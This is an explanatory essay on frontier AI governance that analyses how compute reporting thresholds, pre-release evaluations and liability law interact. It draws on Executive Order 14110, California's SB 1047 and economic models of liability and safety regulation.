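# Combining compute reporting, evaluations and liability in frontier AI governance

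## Compute reporting, evaluations and liability, and where each falls short

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced in existence. Their skill with software or biology is useful to most people, but it could also help a few attack a power grid or build a weapon, and the developer would bear only part of the loss. Governments have therefore proposed, and sometimes enacted, legal measures to change what developers do. Three are common: reports of the computing power used to build a model, tests of the model before release, and liability for the harm it causes afterwards.

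Compute reporting, evaluations and liability each have weaknesses that economists and policy researchers have documented, so legislators tend to combine these instruments. A combination can still fall short if two instruments share a weakness or one undermines the other.

To see how compute reporting, evaluations and liability work, suppose a company trains a large language model, sells access to it over the internet, and a year later learns that criminals have used it to shut down a regional water supply.

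### Before and during training: compute reports

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The company can estimate it before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. If a planned run exceeds the threshold, the company tells a government agency about the run and perhaps how it will protect the finished model from theft. Reporting is useful because officials can ask about chips before there is a model to test.

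Compute measures how much work went into a model, which is only a proxy for what officials want to know, how much damage the model could do. A small model trained on pathogen genomes may fall below the reporting threshold, while a huge one that mostly drafts office email may exceed it. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by connecting it to software tools, which adds little or nothing to the training figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating the threshold. Even an accurate compute report reduces the danger only if someone acts on it.

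### Before release: evaluations

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether the company's model can find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial control software, or give a novice real help with a biological weapon. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers act as attackers. The company then releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back.

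Evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot reliably rule one out. When a test finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions, run out of time, or examined a version that the company later changed. Bommasani and colleagues note that the field still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders rarely learn the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. It argues that testing models in isolation is not enough, because risk also comes from the surrounding software, hardware and management, and can arise from a model that a company uses only internally.

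Writing the test into law does not remove the difficulty. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules are easier to enforce than general principles. But specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, and regulators have limited expertise to write them. The water company's attackers may well have used an ability that no official had thought to include in the test.

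### After harm: liability

Once the water supply has failed, liability law decides who pays. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm its model caused, whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the victims would have to show, for instance, that a careful developer would have run a test that this one skipped.

Liability has an advantage over the other two instruments because no official has to specify in advance what safety requires. The developer, which knows its own model better than officials do, decides where to spend its money. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School lists this difference in knowledge as one of four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules. The others are the chance that injurers cannot pay in full, the chance that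 nobody sues them, and administrative cost.

Developers pay damages only after harm occurs, so liability prevents harm only to the extent that they expect to pay. Deterrence is therefore much weaker when a developer expects to escape suit or to be unable to pay. A developer that cannot pay in full the sum for which it is liable is judgment-proof, in the sense used in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). Even a large firm can be judgment-proof, because the harm may exceed its assets.

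Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can buy a safeguard for $30 million that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard lowers expected harm by $50 million, so it is worth buying. But if the developer has only $4 billion, strict liability gives it too little reason to buy, because the safeguard lowers its expected liability by only 0.5% of $4 billion, or $20 million. Under negligence, the developer would buy the safeguard, provided that a court would treat its absence as carelessness. Skipping it would mean a 1% chance of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $40 million, while a developer that bought it would owe nothing if disaster struck. With $2 billion in assets, the developer would skip the safeguard under either rule.

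The general conditions are short. Let the safeguard cost *c* and lower the probability of harm from *p₀* to *p₁*. Let *H* be the harm, *A* the developer's assets, and *q* the chance that victims sue and win. The developer buys the safeguard

- under strict liability, if *c* < *q*(*p₀* − *p₁*) × the smaller of *A* and *H*;
- under negligence, if *c* < *q p₀* × the smaller of *A* and *H*.

The calculations above set *q* at 1. If victims sue and win only half the time, the safeguard would save even a developer with the full $10 billion just $25 million under strict liability, so the developer would skip it. This weaker motive to take care is called a diluted incentive, whether it comes from limited assets or the chance of escaping suit.

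Shavell shows that when a developer can vary its care by degrees, strict liability produces too little care whenever the developer's assets are less than the harm. Negligence does so only when assets fall below a critical level, which is lower than the harm. This seems to favour negligence for developers with limited assets, but the result depends on courts knowing what a careful developer would have done. That is a demanding assumption for frontier models because evaluation is still immature.

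### Four supporting instruments

Proposals often add other instruments to these three. Liability insurance moves the cost of a judgment to an insurer. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), requiring it tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the developer is, and to weaken the incentive to take care when they cannot. Incident reports give governments information about harms and near misses once a model is in use. In an audit, independent outsiders with access to confidential information check a developer's safety claims and practices. Under release approval, a developer may not put a model on the market until a regulator agrees.

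### Executive Order 14110: compute and test results in one report

The United States government combined compute reporting with evaluations in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety (Federal Register, 2023). Because a company cannot know how well a model will perform at such tasks before training it, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Secretary set better technical conditions.

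The reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. The drafters evidently thought that the same amount of compute could be more dangerous in some kinds of model than in others. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster in one data centre could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

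Companies had to describe their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and how the holders protected them. They had to hand over red-team results and describe what they had done in response. The link between compute and evaluations was loose, because until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to submit results only from relevant tests it had conducted. These covered matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, and a company that had run no such tests had no results to send. The reporting provisions did not bar the release of a model with alarming results or make anyone pay for harm.

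Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that the reporting duties covered systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. The order did not last long enough to show much in practice. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Another order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

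### SB 1047: the full bundle

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have tied safety protocols, testing, audits and legal responsibility to a single compute threshold. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, along with certain expensive modifications of those models. It targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. An attack on a water supply would count if it caused that much damage and the model had carried it out or given precise instructions for it.

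For the company in the example, the duties would have run as follows:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol with a testing procedure.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
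- From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year.
- Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, it had to notify the state's Attorney General.

The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with the harm from an attack that caused $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which were the greater threat.

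The bill held developers to a standard of reasonable care in these suits, which is a negligence standard rather than strict liability. In judging care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of its rivals, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could cite its protocol in its defence but could not rely on it alone. Other liability law stayed in place, including California's general rule that people are liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Courts could also disregard a corporate structure that affiliated companies had set up to limit liability unreasonably, which addressed one of the ways a firm becomes judgment-proof.

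SB 1047 is instructive because its parts supported one another. The protocol specified which tests the company should run, the auditor could check the test records, and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted protocol and audit report. However, the bill did not require approval for release. The company itself judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could challenge that judgment later.

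Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected to the trigger because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. These are the two ways a proxy for risk can fail, by missing dangerous models and by catching harmless uses. He did not object to audits or liability, and he endorsed safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

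The bill's supporters could partly answer this by pointing out that a state agency was to revise the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the bill fixed the $100 million cost condition, allowing adjustments only for inflation, so the agency could not have covered a dangerous model that cost less, however low it set the compute threshold. The developer of such a model would have escaped the protocol, tests, audit and incident reports, because they all depended on the same definition of a covered model. This is correlated failure, in which safeguards miss the same cases because they share a weakness.

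### What adding an instrument can do

There is nonetheless a standard economic argument for combining rules with liability. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a regulator knows too little about each party's risk to set the right rule, and liability gives parties too little incentive to reduce that risk. Neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally better for society. For example, an AI developer might skip a costly biological-weapons test because bankruptcy caps its losses, but would run the test if a statute required it.

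Adding another instrument does not always help. If fear of lawsuits already leads every large developer to test its models for hacking ability, a new duty to run the same test is redundant because it changes nobody's behaviour. An addition can also backfire. If legislators promise immunity from suit to any developer that passes a fixed list of tests, a company may drop the wider testing it used to do and release a less safe model than it would have without the rule.

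## When a second instrument improves on the first

Shavell's 1983 model can be used to work out when a second instrument is worth adding and when it is redundant. A version appeared in 1984 as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. The model covers accidents of any kind, so it can apply to firms that train language models as well as to firms that run chemical plants.

### Shavell's model

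Each firm spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the firm spends more, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm *h*, which differs from firm to firm. Each firm knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms.

Society does best when each firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

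*x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*

A firm should keep spending on care until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected harm. Economists call this the first-best level of care, and it rises with *h*.

Strict liability gives the firm a different sum to minimise. If *q* is the chance that victims sue after an accident and *y* is the firm's assets, the firm minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) means the smaller of the harm and the assets. The firm behaves as if it could cause harm of only *q*·min(*h*, *y*), which dilutes its incentive to take care. Its spending still tracks its risk to some extent, because a firm that could do more harm takes more care, up to the point where the harm equals its assets.

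A regulator, by contrast, can force firms to spend on care but cannot see any firm's *h*, so it must set one standard for everyone. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm posing the average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

When a standard and liability apply together, a firm must meet the standard and also pay for any harm it causes. It therefore spends on safety either what the standard requires or what liability alone would have led it to spend, whichever is larger. The standard raises spending by firms that would have spent less under liability alone. Liability leads other firms to spend more than the standard requires.

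A "standard" here means a certain amount of care that a firm must take before it may operate. Executive Order 14110 set no such standard, since a company could satisfy it by reporting whatever it had done. A law that requires particular tests before release comes closer to setting one.

### A worked example

In Shavell's numerical example, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*) = e^(−0.1*x*), where *x* is the dollars spent on care, so each additional $10 cuts the chance by about 63%. The harm a firm could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, with equal numbers of firms at each step. First-best care runs from $69 for the least dangerous firm to $92 for the most dangerous. These amounts are tiny, but the pattern does not depend on their size.

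If the regulator acts alone, the best standard is $86.12, the right amount for a firm that threatens the average harm of $55,000. Shavell then adds liability under three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The last column of the table gives his standards. The other columns give the average cost per firm, including care and expected harm, calculated from his formula. If every firm took first-best care, that average would be $94.62.

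| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both | Best standard when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

When firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, liability alone leads any firm that threatens harm of $13,000 or more to spend over $70 on care. A $70 standard therefore affects only the firms that threaten $10,000, $11,000 or $12,000, and $70 is the right amount to spend for their average harm of $11,000. A higher standard would make these relatively safe firms waste money and would do little about the more dangerous firms, which already spend more because of liability.

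When firms have assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, liability is weaker, so the standard binds more firms, those that threaten harm of up to $30,000. The average harm these firms threaten is $20,000, for which the right amount to spend on care is $76.

If firms have assets of $60,000 and face a 50% chance of suit, liability leads no firm to spend more than about $80. The regulator gains nothing by lowering the standard, because liability would not make up the difference. The regulator therefore keeps the standard at $86.12, and every firm spends exactly that with or without liability.

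Shavell proves the same pattern holds generally. If the incentive to take care is badly diluted, regulation alone is enough. If the incentive is only somewhat diluted, using both is best, with a lower standard than the regulator would set without liability. If victims always sue and firms can always pay, liability alone produces first-best care and the best regulatory standard is zero.

The table also shows roughly how much a second instrument saves, which the general result does not. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, using both saves only 8 cents per firm compared with the standard alone. (Shavell reports that liability alone beats the standard alone here, but by his formula the standard is better by 5 cents.) With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, adding the standard to liability saves about a tenth of a cent. The large gains come from supplementing an instrument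 that works badly. Adding liability to the standard saves about $1.40 when liability is strong, and adding the standard to liability saves $3.32 when liability is weak.

### Administrative costs

A gain of a few cents matters little if the second instrument costs more than that to run. Shavell's model leaves out administrative costs, though he discusses them at the end of the paper. Courts and lawyers are needed only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check firms whether or not one happens.

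Shavell illustrates the difference by supposing that the liability system costs $200 per accident. The chance of an accident is about 0.0003, so the expected cost is about 6 cents per firm (he prints 18 cents, apparently a slip). That would use up most of the 8 cents that liability saves when firms have $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued. A standard that saves a tenth of a cent would not cover the cost of even the briefest inspection, although he notes that random checks could make inspection much cheaper.

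These costs probably matter less for frontier AI, because there are few developers to check and the possible harm is far greater than the price of an inspection. They would matter more if a legislature extended the same duties to thousands of small developers whose models could do little damage.

### Moderate and catastrophic harm at the same developer

Shavell assumes that each firm can cause only one harm. An AI developer can cause many kinds of harm, and the best mix of instruments may differ from one kind to another.

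This hypothetical case uses invented figures. The developer has $4 billion in assets, as in the earlier example, and Shavell's formula applies to its spending in millions of dollars. Its model could help criminals defraud a bank of $500 million or cause a $100 billion disaster. The bank would sue and win 90% of the time, but victims of the disaster would succeed only half the time because the attackers' use of the model would be harder to prove.

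| | Fraud ($500 million) | Disaster ($100 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First-best care | $39 million | $92 million |
| Care under liability alone | $38 million | $53 million |
| Chance of harm with first-best care | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| Chance of harm under liability alone | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Liability comes close to the right result for the fraud, because the developer can pay the damages and probably will have to. For the disaster, it leaves the chance of harm fifty times too high. If a regulator required $80 million of care against the disaster, the chance would fall to about 0.03% and liability would be redundant, since it would never have led the developer to spend that much. But requiring $80 million of care against the fraud would make the developer spend $42 million more to prevent about $11 million of expected harm.

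This is an argument for aiming mandatory tests at catastrophic abilities and leaving ordinary losses mainly to the courts. SB 1047 roughly followed this division. Its protocol and testing duties concerned critical harm, and it left California's general negligence rule unchanged. The division is less clear when one precaution reduces both kinds of harm. Better monitoring of users, for example, might catch both fraudsters and saboteurs. The threat of a suit from a defrauded bank would then also reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

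### When the regulator knows something the developer does not

Firms in the basic model know their own risks perfectly. That is doubtful for developers of frontier models, who may not know, for example, what a hostile government's hackers could do with their product. Shavell extends the model to cover this by splitting the harm into a part that only the firm knows, between $0 and $90,000, and a part that only the regulator knows, which is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The firm assumes that the three amounts are equally likely.

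When firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard to combine with liability depends heavily on the regulator's private information. If the hidden part is $20,000, firms are underestimating the danger, and the best standard is $81. If it is $10,000, as firms expect on average, the best standard is $70. If it is $0, firms already take more than enough care out of misplaced fear, and the regulator should set no standard. So an agency that learns the danger is greater than developers expect has a reason to regulate even those who face a serious threat of suit. Shavell assumes that the agency cannot tell firms what it knows because the information is too complex or technical. In national security, secrecy could also prevent the agency from telling them.

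Reporting duties can also send information the other way, from developers to the regulator. Suppose the regulator in the basic example learned from a report only whether a firm threatened less than $55,000 of harm. It could then set one standard of about $81 for the safer firms and another of about $90 for the rest. The average cost would fall from $96.12 to $95.18 without any liability. This saves more than liability does when firms have $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued. The calculation assumes that the report sorts firms correctly, which is generous if the report covers training compute.

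### When nobody knows what the courts will require

Shavell's result depends on firms escaping suit or running out of money. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) finds a reason to use liability and regulation together that requires neither condition. In its model, the firm is subject to a negligence rule but does not know how much care a court will demand.

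Uncertainty has two opposing effects on such a firm. It expects to escape liability some of the time, so it ignores part of the harm it might cause. But each extra dollar it spends on care makes a court less likely to find it negligent, which gives the firm a reason to spend more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the right level of care costs $10 million and leaves $2 million of expected harm, and that the developer thinks a court is equally likely to demand more care than this or less. At that point, another $100,000 of care would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. The developer counts only $50,000 of that, because it expects to pay for harm only half the time.

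- If the developer believes that the court's standard lies somewhere between $9 million and $11 million, the extra $100,000 also lowers its chance of being found negligent by 5 percentage points, worth another $100,000. The total benefit to it is $150,000, so it spends more than $10 million.
- If the range is $5 million to $15 million, the same spending lowers that chance by only 1 point, worth $20,000. The total benefit is $70,000, so the developer spends less than $10 million.

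Firms therefore tend to take too much care when there is a little uncertainty and too little when there is a lot. Kolstad and colleagues show that firms also tend to take too little care when additional care is expensive or when they expect courts to be lenient.

In the model, when a regulatory minimum is added, the firm infers that no court will accept less, so it raises its estimate of the legal standard and spends more. This helps if the firm was spending too little but does harm if it was already spending too much. The best minimum is normally below the right level of care, because the firm will exceed it to reduce the risk of losing in court.

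Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology for which courts had little precedent. Frontier AI is in a similar position, because courts have hardly begun to decide what care a developer must take. On their model, a required minimum is more likely to help now than after years of precedent, when it might lead developers to take wasteful precautions. This assumes that courts can still hold a developer liable after it meets the minimum. If compliance were a complete defence, developers would have no reason to do more.

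Unpredictable courts can also justify less liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the risk of mistaken judgments discourages innovation that society would want, and that firms that meet a safety standard should sometimes face lower penalties or no liability. When firms cannot predict a court, they adjust their care in Kolstad and colleagues' model, but may stay out of the business in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's.

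### Larger damages or a second instrument?

In *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000), the economist Patrick Schmitz argues that neither Shavell nor Kolstad and colleagues adequately explained why regulation and liability would be used together. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, the regulator could get the right result by requiring the right level of care, so Schmitz asks why liability is needed. He also argues, against Shavell, that courts could correct for the chance that a firm escapes suit. If victims sue only half the time, a court can award twice the harm, and the firm's expected damages will equal the harm as long as it can pay.

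Schmitz proves that with damages adjusted in this way, and with equally wealthy firms, using both instruments is never better than using the better one alone. When a firm can pay for the harm, liability already produces the right care, and a standard could only add waste. When firms are too poor for liability to work well, a standard high enough to help will require more care than liability could induce.

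Shavell's example supports his claim. When firms have $70,000 in assets and face a 65% chance of suit, multiplying damages by 1/0.65, or about 1.5, would reduce the average cost under liability alone to $95.56, below the $96.04 cost of using liability and the standard together with ordinary damages. When firms have $60,000 and face a 50% chance of suit, doubling damages still leaves the cost of liability alone at $98.11, above the $96.12 of the standard alone, because the firms cannot pay the larger awards.

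For AI, multiplying damages is a serious alternative to adding a rule, at least where harm is moderate. But it requires someone to estimate the chance that a victim will sue successfully, which is hard for attacks whose connection to a model may never be discovered. It also does nothing about a disaster that exceeds the developer's assets, because the developer already could not pay the damages before they were multiplied.

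Schmitz also shows that joint use can be best when some firms are richer than others. The standard controls the poorer firms, for whom liability is a weak threat, and liability leads many of the richer ones to take more care than the standard requires. Joint use is sure to beat either instrument alone if the poor firms are poor enough and numerous enough, and the rich firms are rich enough. The best standard is again lower than it would be without liability, because it should not burden rich firms that liability already controls well.

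AI developers range from some of the world's largest companies to start-ups with few assets apart from their models. Schmitz considers holding poor firms to a standard and relying on liability alone for rich ones, but he thinks this could be unacceptable because it might violate equal protection. SB 1047 did something close to the reverse. Its duties applied only to developers of models that cost over $100 million to train, who are likely to be richer than most. That makes sense only if the harm is so large that even they could not pay for it.

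### Victims who cannot be fully compensated

These models all treat victims as passive, but a water utility can keep manual controls in case its software fails, and people can avoid a hazard they know about. D'Antoni and Tabbach study victims who can affect their own exposure in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019). They find that negligence liability alone works badly when compensation is only partial, as it is after death or serious injury, and that the best policy may then combine it with regulation, which can let courts enforce a higher standard of care.

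A regulatory minimum might do this by making negligence more expensive. Suppose that meeting the court's standard costs a developer $50 million, while ignoring it means an expected $40 million in damages, which is too low because money does not make up for lost lives. The developer chooses to be negligent. Now suppose that a regulator requires $20 million of precautions, which reduce the expected damages to $35 million. Being negligent now costs the developer $55 million in total, so it spends the $50 million and meets the court's standard, even though the regulator requires much less.

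D'Antoni and Tabbach likewise conclude that the regulatory standard should be lower than the negligence standard. Shavell, Kolstad and colleagues, and Schmitz reach a similar conclusion by different arguments. They find that where it is worthwhile to use both regulation and liability, the regulator should require less than it would without liability. The agreement is reassuring, but all four results are theoretical, and none of the models was designed for AI.

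### The theory of the second best

A regulator that overlooked this advice could do harm with a well-designed rule. Suppose that firms in Shavell's example have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and that a regulator imposes the $86.12 standard that would be best without liability. The standard raises the average cost to society from $94.73 to $95.80. There are fewer accidents, but the safer firms spend more on preventing them than the accidents would cost.

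A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the regulator correctly sets the standard at $70 because liability is in place, and the legislature later shields any firm that meets the standard from suit. Every firm then spends exactly $70. Average expected harm rises from about $11 per firm to about $50, and total cost rises to about $120. The legislature might have had a good reason for the shield, such as the unpredictability of courts, but the low standard was safe only because firms that met it could still be sued.

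These are examples of a general problem that Lipsey and Lancaster described in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy that works as well as possible meets several conditions at once. If an obstacle prevents one from being met, there is no reason to presume that meeting the others will improve matters. Economists call such an obstacle a distortion, and removing one distortion can make the outcome worse while another remains.

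Their own illustration was a small country that makes one good, imports two others and taxes both imports. Each tariff is a distortion because it makes people buy too much of the home-made good. Abolishing one tariff doesn't necessarily help, because if the goods are substitutes, it draws buyers away from the other import as well as from the home-made good, and they were already buying too little of that import. Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives figures for a similar economy with three equally important goods. If one good carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, the best tax on a second good is 4.8%. Abolishing the second tax makes people worse off unless it was above 9.8% to begin with.

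AI governance has at least two distortions: liability gives a diluted incentive, and the regulator doesn't know individual risks. The best response to either depends on how severe the other is, which is why the right standard in Shavell's example rises from $70 to $86.12 as liability weakens. Lipsey notes that the theorem applies to any goal someone is trying to maximise, so it covers safety as well as economic welfare.

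The theorem removes the presumption that a partial reform will help, but it does not show that partial reforms usually fail. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) also rejects the charge that the theorem excuses any intervention someone happens to favour. It starts from the view that markets are the best known way of allocating resources, so anyone who wants to depart from them must argue persuasively for doing so.

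Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that when policymakers don't know whether a change will help, they should apply the rule that would be right in an undistorted world. He assumed that each further step away from the best policy does more damage than the one before, so a wrong guess does more harm than a right guess does good. Lipsey replies that this reasoning favours keeping whatever policy is already in place. He adds that the assumption cannot hold everywhere, because even a ruinous tax on one good cannot reduce a whole country's welfare to zero. Without the assumption, there is no general reason to consider either Ng's rule or the status quo the safe choice.

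The theorem also does not apply when two distortions do not affect each other. A duty to guard model weights against theft may have little to do with liability for a chatbot's libels, in which case a legislature can improve one without worrying about the other. Lipsey warns that he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases of such independence in real economies. The theorem also concerns the conditions for a good outcome rather than the outcome itself, so the risk that an added safeguard will backfire is no reason to doubt that fewer disasters are better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that if we describe outcomes by the things we value for their own sake, and more of each is always better, the best outcome we can reach may still be the closest to the ideal.

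Lipsey thinks that economists can give useful advice when the goal is narrow, such as cutting a pollutant by a given amount at the lowest cost, and they can measure the main side effects. For AI, this would mean taking one danger, such as an attack on a water supply, and asking what precautions each developer takes against it now, which of them it takes for fear of being sued, and what it would drop or add if the law changed.

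## Compute thresholds as the trigger for evaluations

Compute thresholds and evaluations do not substitute for each other. The threshold determines which models testers examine, and the evaluation determines what they find, so a dangerous model gets through if either one fails. In Shavell's model, by contrast, a standard and liability partly substitute for each other, because a firm takes either the care the standard requires or the care liability induces, whichever is greater.

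### From estimate to decision

The usual sequence is estimate, notification, evaluation and decision. The developer first estimates how much compute a planned training run will use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the arithmetic for one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 20,000 of these chips would need about six months to reach 10^26. Developers have their own reason to estimate carefully, because a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars.

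If the compute estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer notifies the regulator, which can require precautions during the training run, such as securing the model weights. After training, testers evaluate the model and someone decides whether to release it. SB 1047 would have initially left that decision to the developer. By contrast, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

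Suppose that testers examine only the models that developers report. Call the share of dangerous models that exceed the threshold the trigger's coverage, and the share of those that testing identifies the detection rate. Then

share of dangerous models caught = coverage × detection rate

If the compute threshold covers 60% of dangerous models and evaluations detect 90% of those covered, the system catches 54% of dangerous models. Perfect evaluations would raise that only to 60%. Improving either coverage or detection helps more when the other is high. For example, raising the detection rate by ten percentage points adds 6 points to the share caught when coverage is 60%, and 9 points when it is 90%.

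Catching a model prevents harm only if someone acts on the finding. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal modelled on banking regulation, argues that researchers have put much more work into discovering AI risks than into making sure that discovery leads to action. If officials acted on only four findings in five, the 54% would fall to 43%.

### Why training compute misleads

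Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk, but each correlation is imperfect and the errors add up. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

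Some of the error comes from what happens after training. Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses to produce its answers. Users can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing among them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that does more work per answer. These figures are a rough illustration, not measurements. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the gains are also limited. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it, because performance plateaus and getting past each plateau takes substantial research.

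If a legislature counted inference compute towards the threshold, the total would depend on how people used the model. The same model might be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and the developer could not know which in advance.

Training has also changed. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then refine it in post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training, which let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance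 by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The exact amounts are uncertain, and the comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. But thresholds apply to the training of a particular model, so a threshold set between these two would have triggered evaluations for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable GPT-5.

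This does not show that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training had started from a small base. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, a developer could keep expanding post-training only by increasing total training compute.

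Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, creates a different counting problem. Training the smaller model may take little compute, even though much of its ability comes from the larger one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including all of it could push every small model trained on those outputs over the threshold, while leaving it out would give a capable model a misleadingly low total. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but generating data takes far less compute than training the model that generates it.

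Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers get more from each operation, so models at a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI concluded that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. Some of those models may have been trained with too little compute to reach a threshold designed for the frontier.

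### The dispute over a first filter

Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are still useful if regulators use them only to decide which models to examine. A first filter has to work before there is a model to test, which rules out capability scores and user numbers. Compute can be estimated in advance, and cloud companies could check the figures without learning a developer's trade secrets. With a given training method, a developer also cannot cut compute without making the model less capable. Because compute is expensive, a threshold spares most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices.

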